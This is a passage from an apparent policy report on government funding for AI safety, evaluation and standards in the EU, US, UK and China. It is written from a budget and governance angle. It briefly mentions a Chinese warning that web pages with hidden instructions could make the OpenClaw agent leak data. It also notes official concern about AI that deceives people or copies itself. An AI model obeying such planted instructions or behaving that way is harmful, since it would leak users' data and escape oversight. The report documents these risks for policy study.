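Because the EU relies on companies to pay for much of its safety work, it can reduce that work without cutting its own budget. For example, a company that planned to spend €1 million on risk management for a hiring tool in 2026 can now wait until late 2027. This partly resembles Abiri's Regulation Sacrifice, in which a government gives up oversight to gain a competitive advantage. However, lawmakers kept the rules for the most powerful models and banned additional uses of AI, including systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Late standards might also have forced a delay even without competitive framing.

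The same amendments expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this expansion among the main changes. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 people, 15 from existing staff and 38 new. It put the cost at €4.1 million in 2026, €7.7 million in 2027 and €8.2 million afterwards.

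To pay for this, the Commission planned to take €6.3 million for 2027 from the part of Digital Europe that funds the development and use of AI. It did not ask for a bigger overall budget. The proposal, though justified by competitiveness, would therefore move a small amount of money from capability to enforcement, the reverse of displacement. Not all of the money would pay for safety work as defined here, because some of the new staff would handle legal procedures or run a program in which companies can try out new AI systems under supervision.

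Forkast reported that in August 2026 the AI Office was recruiting 40 contract employees, which would bring its staff to about 165. But the Commission had said that the office's existing staff could handle only its old responsibilities, so the new employees may do little to strengthen its supervision of the most advanced models.

Criticism of the office's resources continued after enforcement began, and by October the Commission faced complaints about the pace and staffing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended regulation, arguing that innovation depends on trust. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

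Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Based on the Commission's staff costs, this would cost between €16 million and €30 million a year, or at most 3% of the EU's annual target for AI spending. The EU could afford that without giving up any of its larger computing projects, so competition for money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding enough specialists may be harder, since the Commission has acknowledged that national governments are already struggling to recruit them.

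## China: state AI investment and the pairing of development with security

The Chinese government does not publish how much it spends on AI or how much of that goes to safety. Outsiders estimate total spending from a small, well-documented part of the research budget, and they can trace safety money only through individual grants. Official language is also ambiguous, because Chinese officials routinely promise to balance development with *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security" and can cover anything from unreliable models to banned political speech.

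### How outsiders estimate the total

China funds AI through national research programs run by ministries, basic research grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), and grants from provinces and cities. The state also supports large laboratories and invests in companies through guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that seek private partners. The American think tank ITIF (2024) found state support particularly effective for AI companies in regions that private investors tend to overlook.

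Counting guidance funds can easily inflate an estimate of state AI spending. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), but it will invest that money over many years and is meant to earn it back, whereas a research grant is spent once and earns the government nothing directly.

The best-documented estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, worked out civilian research spending for 2018 in four steps:

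1. They took the finance ministry's totals for the year, 64.9 billion yuan for basic research and 371.8 billion yuan for applied research and development.
2. To find AI's share of basic research, they examined NSFC's grants. A keyword search put it at 3.1% of the money, while NSFC's own categories put it at 1.2%, so they used a range of 1% to 3%.
3. For applied work, they read funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 subprojects. Only 22 concerned AI on a strict test, but 85 did on a generous test that included robotics and "smart" systems. After allowing for the size of each program, they settled on 3% to 10%.
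4. They multiplied these shares by the ministry's totals and got 11.7 billion to 39 billion yuan, or $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

Their military figure is much rougher. The ministry left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, that 60% went to research and development, and that at most 10% of that went to AI, which gives a ceiling of $2.7 billion. They had low to moderate confidence in their overall finding of "a few billion dollars", but more confidence that China was not spending tens of billions a year on AI research.

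The weakest step in Acharya and Arnold's civilian estimate is the extrapolation from two programs to the whole research budget. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organization, calculated that the two programs accounted for only about 10% of the $60 billion that China spent on civilian research and development in 2018. It doubted that anyone could analyze the rest as closely, according to Conservative Daily News (2020). If AI's share of the other 90% was half its share of the two programs, the civilian total would fall by 45%. Conservative Daily News quoted IDA correctly but described the $60 billion in its own words as spending on AI, which shows how inflated figures spread.

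IDA also made an estimate without extrapolating. It added up only the AI projects it could identify and at least partly compare with American federal spending, and it left out neighboring fields such as robotics. The total was $138 million, which IDA presented as a lower bound.

The US military has given much higher figures. Air Force Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson put China's spending on "artificial intelligence systems" at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020, according to Computing's *China is not dramatically outspending the US government on AI research*. MIT Technology Review observed that CSET's numbers contradicted the prevailing story. Most of China's AI spending seemed to be civilian, while the United States planned to spend most of its own AI money on defense. In 2021, CSET examined more than 18,300 People's Liberation Army contracts and found that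 China's military might be spending as much on AI as the US military, or more, according to the South China Morning Post.

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Identifiable civilian AI research | At least $138 million |
| Acharya and Arnold, civilian | Public AI research in 2018 | $1.7–5.7 billion |
| Acharya and Arnold, military | Military AI research in 2018 | Up to $2.7 billion |
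| CSET, 2021 | Military purchases of AI | Over $1.6 billion a year |
| US Air Force | All "AI systems" in 2017 | $12 billion |
| Bank of America | Government capital spending on AI in 2025 | Up to $56 billion |

The largest figure is about 400 times the smallest, mainly because the figures measure different things. None gives a current total for public AI research. Acharya and Arnold's data are eight years old, and Chinese science budgets have grown since. NSFC's main fund rose by 6.09% in 2026, to 41.86 billion yuan, or about $6.15 billion (CGTN, 2026), but the published total does not show how much goes to AI.

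### Leadership and security in the national strategies

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". By 2030 China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", in the translation that Acharya and Arnold quote. The cabinet also wanted AI's development to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and aimed to be able to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025. The plan's best-known number, a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, is a target for business output rather than a budget.

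The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. The State Council aimed for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It promised more public funding without giving an amount. On security, it called for protection against opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and discrimination, and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. It also described AI as an international public good.

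The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) returned to stronger language. It promises "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, saw more confidence than five years earlier, when policymakers still worried about falling too far behind the United States. Tech Jacks Solutions counted more than 50 mentions of AI in the plan and quoted a pledge to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

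Self-reliance is a large part of the plan. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) noted that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" on chips, machine tools, basic software and other technologies in which China wants to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. It wanted China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI, and in the next sentence it asked for stronger governance, including laws and ethical rules.

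In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is addressed to other governments and emphasizes cooperation and help for poorer countries. It covers safety more fully than the other three texts, proposing risk testing, shared information about threats, and more investment in making AI explainable, transparent and safe, though the plan itself commits no money. The *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety and tracks Chinese policy, called the safety proposals detailed but found it unclear how they would be carried out.

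All four texts pair progress with security. Xi Jinping did the same at a Politburo study session in April 2025, when he called for both self-reliance and "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* noted that these themes were not new but took the session as a sign that top leaders were paying closer attention. It is unclear from this pairing how officials choose when the two goals conflict, since a ministry could cite it to justify either delaying a risky model or funding a faster one.

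### Whether race language is mainly Western

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the AI race began as a fiction depends partly on the claim that China never joined it. Chinese leaders' statements to foreign audiences support this claim. At Davos in January 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained AI competition (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. This could end a two-year freeze in direct talks about AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

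Chinese research funding documents use competitive language. NSFC presented its 2026 call for research on explainable AI, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), as support for China's "dominant position" in a new round of international scientific competition. The office that runs China's national AI megaproject wants the country to occupy the commanding heights of AI technology. A provincial call for major projects, *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南*, sets out an "AI first" strategy and uses nearly the same military metaphor.

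These calls are closer to actual spending than a speech at Davos is, so they are strong evidence against the idea that competitive framing is mainly Western. But they differ from American race rhetoric in that they do not name the United States, and they describe competition across science and industry more often than a race to a single decisive invention.

Even the second difference is only partial, because although the AI Plus policy leaves out AGI, the provincial call seeks breakthroughs in AGI's "key technologies." NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* shows that Shanghai's city government has a research program named after AGI. Among other things, the city offered 500,000 yuan per project for work on models that improve autonomously.

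The repetition is also a reason to be careful about counting phrases. When a province uses almost the same words as a national office, its officials may just be showing loyalty to national policy. A count of competitive phrases in Chinese funding calls could then measure how closely officials copy Beijing's vocabulary rather than how strongly a sense of rivalry affects their choices.

### Safety research in Chinese grants

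NSFC has funded research that would count as AI safety in any country. In 2024 it ran a two-year program on data science and AI, with 35 million yuan (about $5 million) for 10 to 15 projects. The last of its three areas was AI governance and safety. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”* lists that area's topics as testing whether people can trust AI agents, making models inherently secure and controllable, and aligning AI with ethical values. If NSFC divided the money evenly among the three areas, safety and governance received about 11.7 million yuan ($1.7 million).

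Parts of that area do not fit a strict definition of safety. The topic on controllable models combined research on the models' internal weaknesses with watermarks to protect their owners' copyright. The topic on ethical values included red-teaming but also ways to recognize AI-generated content.

None of the 11 research directions for 2026 in NSFC's program on explainable AI is mainly about safety, although the program sounds even closer to safety research. Its stated starting point is that deep learning is hard to interpret and unreliable when conditions change. The directions include designing fusion reactors, developing aircraft engines and reading pathology slides. One is to study why large networks memorize some things and reason about others. This could help people understand models, but applicants must also use the results to design a network that outperforms the standard one. Another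 is to build simulated worlds for robots, with safe decision-making as one part of the project.

NSFC planned to award about five grants of 2 million yuan and four of 3 million to 5 million yuan, all for three years. The total is 22 million to 30 million yuan, less than 0.1% of one year's NSFC fund. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) also remarked on the modest grants and the emphasis on scientific applications. The program already funded uses of AI in physics, health and materials in 2025, according to the translators of NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, so its applied emphasis in 2026 is not evidence that officials had recently taken money from safety.

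The national AI megaproject shows more clearly how safety competes with other goals. Its first open call for 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, lists six tasks and up to 43 projects. One task, with three projects, is to build tools that detect and repair scientific hallucinations. The tools should catch at least 90% of false citations, flag experiments that can't be done, and reduce a model's hallucination rate by at least 15%. They also have to handle attacks that come through external software the model uses.

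This is reliability research, which this report counts as safety, so safety has 17% of the tasks but only 7% of the projects. The project office did not publish grant sizes, so these figures do not show safety's share of the money. The office required applicants to raise at least four yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the national budget, so counting a project's whole cost as central government spending would overstate that spending at least fivefold.

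Local governments fund safety too, although the amounts are even harder to find. Hunan province's *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南* groups the built-in security of large models with new network designs, reasoning and multi-agent systems under one topic, so a team could win a grant on that topic without working on security.

### The laboratories and the safety association

Published research gives a better idea of activity than the grants do. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Of the 28 main research groups it identified, 20 were at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution whose director also leads a national standards group on AI safety, co-authored about one paper in ten.

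An increase of 58% in ten months suggests that more researchers are working on safety, or that the same researchers are publishing more. But two single months are weak evidence of a trend, and AI tools have made papers quicker to write. Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops its own models, so its total budget would be a poor measure of its safety spending even if it were public.

Independent AI safety groups in China seem to have very little funding. Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, described it as "basically no money" and argued that China's charity rules favor established institutions. The state is therefore a more important funder than in the United States or Britain, where private donors have paid for much of the early safety research. A Chinese researcher whose topic does not interest a ministry or a university has few other places to apply.

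The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, so its members' budgets pay for most of its work, and no public figure isolates that spending. Its name pairs safety with development, as the national strategies do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the association in the context of growing official interest in using AI for economic growth after DeepSeek released its R1 model. At the 2025 World AI Conference, the association held the event's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

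Government bodies also test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for its safety and security assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Both would count as evaluation, but neither has a published cost.

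### What counts as AI safety in China

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values". Technical requirements from February 2024 list 31 risks that developers must test for. Eight concern violations of those values, including calls to overthrow the state or divide the country, as well as terrorism and violent content. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate for their purpose. The introduction also urges developers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but the 31 risks do not include these dangers.

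Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that China cares about the same AI safety risks as the United States. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, objected that a substantial part of the tests set by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, checks for agreement with the Party's definitions of safety. Both claims can be true, since the regulator can worry about both engineered viruses and forbidden opinions. Developers can also use much the same techniques to train a model to refuse questions about a banned protest and requests for bomb-making instructions.

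Some official warnings mix the two kinds of danger. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security released a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The first warning is about control of an AI system. The second could be too, but a censor might also use it to justify removing accurate reports.

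Officials have paid less attention to the risk of losing control of advanced AI, though this may be changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the country's AI regulator was itself drawing attention to loss of control and to AI's uses in biology. This could lead to funding for research on these risks, but does not guarantee it.

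To compare China's safety share with other countries', spending on content control must be excluded from the numerator. Suppose a testing center spends 100 million yuan, of which 60 million goes to checking for forbidden political content. Its safety and evaluation spending is then 40 million yuan, even if it reports all 100 million as *anquan*. The same rule excludes the $5 million that the US administration requested for CAISI's work on free speech and American values. The adjustment could be much larger in China, where AI services offered to the public must pass tests that cover political content.

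### A range for the safety share

The visible grants amount to tens of millions of yuan, but the laboratories, ministries and provinces could be spending many times more. To show how little anyone can conclude from the visible grants, the next table compares two hypothetical amounts of safety spending with the lowest and highest civilian totals from Acharya and Arnold.

| Assumed safety spending | Share if the total is 11.7 billion yuan | Share if the total is 39 billion yuan |
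|---|---|---|
| 100 million yuan | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 billion yuan | 8.5% | 2.6% |

The highest share is 33 times the lowest, and the real uncertainty is greater because the totals are for 2018. These figures are too uncertain to rank China against Britain or the United States.

In October 2023 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, proposed that AI companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety and that governments fund safety and governance research in the same proportion. A third of even the lowest 2018 total would be 3.9 billion yuan a year, more than 9% of NSFC's entire fund for 2026. China is probably not spending that much on safety, since spending on that scale would probably be visible in the calls for projects, which instead offer a few grants of a few million yuan each.

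The Chinese case is also a poor test of whether competitive framing displaced safety research. The government was already describing AI as a field of international competition in 2017, before large language models and most of today's safety research existed, so there is no earlier period without that framing to compare. The funding calls show that officials who want China to lead will also pay for research on hallucinations and controllable models, but not whether they would have paid for more if they had cared less about leading. A better test would follow one program for several years and record the grant sizes and number of safety topics in each call. NSFC's explainable AI program is a good candidate because NSFC publishes a new list of topics and grant sizes every year.

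## The standards bodies each government pays for

Besides research and testing, governments help pay for AI standards, which are published documents on how to build, manage or test a system. A good standard can spread one laboratory's safety method to hundreds of companies. It can also help a country's companies sell abroad, and governments often cite both benefits when they fund the work.

### How a standard differs from a model evaluation

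Suppose two laboratories test how often a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon. The first asks each question once and finds that the chatbot complies 2% of the time. The second asks each question ten times and records a failure if the chatbot complies at least once. If the attempts are independent, the second laboratory will find a failure rate of

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Both laboratories tested the same model honestly, but one result is nine times the other. A standard test method would fix the number of attempts, the type of question and the definition of compliance, so buyers and regulators could compare results.

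A one-off evaluation, such as CAISI's report on DeepSeek's models, gives a result for particular models at a particular time. A standard gives testers a method they can apply to every later model, but it may not set a threshold for passing. The standard in this example could specify exactly how to arrive at 18% without stating whether 18% is acceptable, so Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of evaluations without thresholds can apply to standards too.

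Under the definitions used here, evaluation spending includes money for developing such a test method, but not money for a standard that lets AI agents from different companies exchange data, because that standard mainly makes the agents more useful. Standards programs often pay for both kinds of work from the same budget.

### Who pays for the work

Committees of experts write most standards, and the experts' employers usually cover their salaries and travel, so much of the cost never appears in a public budget. Governments fund measurement laboratories, help pay for some secretariats (the staff who organize meetings and circulate drafts), and give grants to groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. Many standards bodies also earn money by selling the standards. The German body, DIN (2026), listed a draft European standard on AI risk management at prices starting at €173.40.

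Companies supply most of the members of many technical committees, but the makeup of Europe's main AI committee is in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee. The European Commission replied by citing a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Whether companies dominate the committee may depend on who counts as independent, since the complaint also asked for consultants to disclose their clients. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the official membership list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

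The sale of standards also affects what the public can see. The Commission argued that releasing the committee's working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press for more openness. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission had by then proposed free access to standards that support EU law. If free access reduces sales, governments may have to pay for more of the work.

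### The United States: measurement science and voluntary guidance

NIST has about $45 million for AI work outside CAISI in FY2026, which covers more than standards. Congress's instructions, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, describe NIST's AI money as for "research and measurement science", which includes laboratory work that may never lead to a standard. CAISI also works on standards, so separating its budget from the rest of NIST's AI money does not separate testing from standards.

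NIST's best-known AI document is its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It sorts an organization's work into four functions. "Govern" assigns responsibility for risks, "map" identifies who could be harmed and how, "measure" tests for those harms, and "manage" decides what to do about them. The framework is voluntary. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That instruction changed the framework's purpose but not its four functions or any budget line.

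In February 2026 CAISI launched a program on standards for AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf for hours at a time. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three parts:

1. Helping industry develop standards for agents, and supporting American leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Encouraging open-source protocols, which are shared rules that let agents communicate with each other and with other software.
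3. Research on the security of agents and on how to establish an agent's identity.

The third part is closest to safety research. If an agent can prove whom it works for, a bank can refuse orders from an impostor, and investigators can trace a harmful action to whoever authorized it. The first two parts are mainly about adoption and market position, though industry standards could also cover safety. NIST's announcement gives no budget for the program or any of its parts.

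Companies can come under pressure to follow American standards even when no law requires it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions and others to take part early, before the agent standards influenced government purchasing and supervisors' decisions. A company might then follow a voluntary standard to avoid losing federal contracts.

### The United Kingdom: a measurement budget with no AI line

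British public money for standards goes largely through the National Measurement System, which supports work ranging from atomic clocks to radiation doses. DSIT plans to give it £131 million in 2026-27, rising to £145 million in 2029-30, for a total of £558 million over the four years. There is no separate amount for AI. Even if a tenth of the 2026-27 budget went to AI, that would be about £13 million, much less than the £60 million planned for AISI that year.

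Three organizations do most of the UK's work on AI standards. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government-owned company, is the country's main measurement laboratory and studies how far people can rely on data and algorithms. The British Standards Institution (BSI), a private body with a royal charter, represents the UK on international committees and earns most of its income from certification, training and sales. The AI Standards Hub, launched in 2022, is a partnership between BSI, NPL and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Hub trains people to take part in standards committees, and ministers backed it partly to increase British influence on global standards.

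BSI's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Britain has had no vote on EU laws, including the AI Act, since it left the bloc, but through BSI it can still help write the Act's technical details. The European standards bodies include members from outside the EU, and slides from Danish Standards list BSI among the national bodies that provide secretariats for Europe's AI committee or its working groups. British experts have also led some of the working groups.

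### The European Union: late standards with legal effects

European standards have the clearest link to AI safety law. They come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, according to Euronews (2025). In June 2021 they created a joint AI committee, JTC 21. The European Commission asked them in 2023 to write standards for the AI Act, then amended the request in 2025 to match the final law.

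The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers, including risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models follow a separate code of practice, so these standards do little to control the models that AISI and CAISI test.

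A draft normally passes through several stages before it has legal effect:

1. Experts in a working group write it.
2. National bodies collect comments from the public in a stage called the enquiry.
3. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law.
5. If the Commission approves, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Companies may still choose another way to comply, but a company that follows a listed standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. This gives a European standard much more legal force than NIST's framework and makes a mistake in it more serious. If a standard's robustness test is too weak, a company can pass it and still be presumed to meet the legal requirement for robustness.

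CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in August 2025, but that April they told Euronews that the work would run into 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blamed the tight timetable, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards. Smith described heated disputes over working methods and who could participate in a post for Britain's AI Standards Hub.

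More public money might have eased the shortage of resources, but it would not have settled those disputes. The delay is therefore weak evidence that spending on computing centers had left safety work short of money.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, worried about delays, adopted emergency measures aimed at having the key standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote.

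The first of the standards the Commission requested, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, which covers the procedures a company uses to control and document how it develops and maintains its AI systems. The risk management standard was still a draft, and the German enquiry on it closed on November 11, seven weeks before the end-of-year target. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, so the count overstates progress on the Commission's request.

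The EU's spending on this work is hard to isolate. The Commission has awarded CEN and CENELEC several grants for AI Act standards, but its FAQ does not list the amounts. EISMEA's *Support to Standardisation activities* (2026) describes a 2026 call that offered €7.33 million for 17 topics. One was data quality for AI, and others included toy safety and compostable packaging. An equal split would give the AI topic about €430,000.

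The Commission also pays four organizations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in standards work. Their grants average about €4.2 million a year in total, which again covers all subjects, not just AI. Consumer and union representatives are active in JTC 21, while the environmental group mostly observes. Another program, StandICT, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on digital standards, or roughly €7,800 each. That might cover some travel and a few weeks of work, whereas a large company can employ standards staff full time.

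### China: state committees and international ambitions

The Chinese state is more directly involved in writing standards. The national standards agency oversees technical committees, and state research institutes run many of their secretariats. An AI subcommittee covers subjects such as terminology, computing and applications. The national cybersecurity committee, TC260, handles much of the work on AI safety and security, and wrote the February 2024 safety requirements for chatbots. The industry ministry has also set up its own AI standards committee.

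China has both mandatory and recommended national standards. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has governed how services label AI-generated content. The 2024 requirements became the basis for a recommended standard, which companies can legally decline to follow, but a company that wants regulators to approve a public chatbot has a strong reason to comply. As with other Chinese safety spending, a strict count would have to exclude work on tests for forbidden political content.

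In 2024 four Chinese government agencies set out a plan for more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026. They also wanted China to help write more than 20 international ones. Safety and governance was one of the plan's seven parts. The plan did not include a budget, and the state does not publish how much its committees and institutes spend on AI.

Public support for international work is also scattered. Some local governments pay bonuses to companies that lead the writing of an international standard. These payments can increase the number of Chinese proposals, but they may also reward companies for submitting weak ones. The bonuses also cover standards in other fields, such as batteries, so adding them up would not produce a figure for AI either.

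### Comparing the four budgets

| System | Public money that can be identified | Legal force | Stated purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $45 million in FY2026 for NIST's AI work outside CAISI | Voluntary | Trust, adoption and American dominance |
| United Kingdom | £131 million in 2026-27 for measurement in all fields | Voluntary | Reliable measurement and influence on global standards |
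| European Union | €7.33 million in a 2026 call on 17 topics, plus AI grants of unknown size | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity for listed standards | Safety, legal certainty and competitiveness |
| China | No AI figure | Some mandatory, others recommended | Industrial growth, security and international influence |

Only the American amount is specifically for AI, and it includes research that the EU would fund through Horizon Europe instead. The European amount leaves out what national governments give their own standards bodies. None of the four amounts includes the time of company experts, which may be the largest cost. The table therefore cannot show which government spends most on AI standards, let alone on standards for safety.

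A budget's size is also a poor guide to its effect. A few million euros in grants could support a standard that changes how thousands of companies test their products, because the AI Act gives them a reason to follow it, while companies could ignore a better method that NIST spent ten times as much to develop.

### Protecting people and winning markets

Companies can win markets when their products already comply with a standard, because their rivals have to redesign theirs. If the standard relies on a patented technique, the patent's owner may also collect fees. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt the agency's standards as policy, so companies that helped write them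 could gain an advantage where they hoped to sell cameras.

American officials have a similar goal for AI agents. NIST presented its agent initiative as a way of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and, in the same sentence, promised to support industry-led standards. The EU also treats standards as an economic tool. At a March 2026 hearing, a Commission official called reform of the EU's standards law a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the bloc's economic strategy, according to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

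The Commission put safety first when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for how organizations manage their use and development of AI, as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management requirements. Accepting it would have saved time and let companies that had already adopted it use one system in Europe and elsewhere. But the standard's idea of risk and its overall aim differed too much from those of the Act. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organization's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the danger that a biased hiring tool will damage its reputation without doing enough for the applicants the tool rejects.

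That decision made the standard more protective on paper, but it meant JTC 21 had to write a new standard. The two motives conflicted over the resulting delay. Companies wanted to know how to comply before the high-risk rules applied, and the Commission cited the late standards when it proposed delaying those rules as part of its competitiveness program. Rejected applicants and others the rules were meant to protect have to wait up to 16 months longer. Quality management was only one of ten areas, so accepting the international standard alone would not have prevented the delay.

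The emergency measures of October 2025 involved a similar choice. If a draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group pointed out that a robustness test misses a common failure, companies could still use the test until the revision appeared. But a slower process could leave companies with no standard and give politicians another reason to postpone the law. In October 2026 the Commission proposed making faster work permanent and cutting the average development time from six years to four. The proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready.

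A proposed restriction in the United States could put rivalry ahead of safety more directly. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from two senators of each party, would have CAISI support voluntary standards for testing AI but give it no new power to enforce them. It would also bar organizations controlled or influenced by certain foreign governments, including China's, from using any of the center's resources. The ban could keep sensitive information about American models from reaching a rival. But if it covered tools for checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, Chinese developers would find it harder to detect that danger in their own models, and a pathogen made with a Chinese model could still reach the United States.

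## Whether race rhetoric predicts the allocation

NIST used the same language of global leadership for three fields in its FY2027 request but sought more money only for AI, so the language alone does not determine the amount requested. Finding out whether more race rhetoric usually goes with more or less safety money requires measuring the rhetoric and comparing it with budgets. Researchers have done much of the measuring, but none of the studies discussed here compares its scores with money a legislature provided.

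### Measuring the rhetoric

An early study, CSET's *Mainframes* (2020), searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for passages that describe AI development as a race, and sorted them by purpose. Most explained the state of the world, while others criticized the idea of a race or used it to call for action. The Americans most often linked to calls for action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The distinction matters for budgets because reporting that two countries are competing is different from requesting money.

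*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 325 American news sources, looking for terms such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. Competition was the most common of the four themes tracked, but it appeared in only 1.3% of articles that mentioned AI in 2020. Anyone can repeat such a search, but it misses arguments made in other words. For example, the advocates who asked Congress to protect "the United States' edge" used none of the terms that Imbrie and colleagues give as examples.

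Human readers can catch such phrases, but they may not agree with each other. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, had annotators mark competitive passages in about 19,000 news documents, a tenth of which two people read independently. The pairs agreed on 97% of documents and 87% of paragraphs. These figures are less impressive than they look, because only about 7% of the documents on AI, and 7% of the paragraphs, contained such a passage. Two people who each marked 7% of paragraphs at random would agree on

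0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 87%

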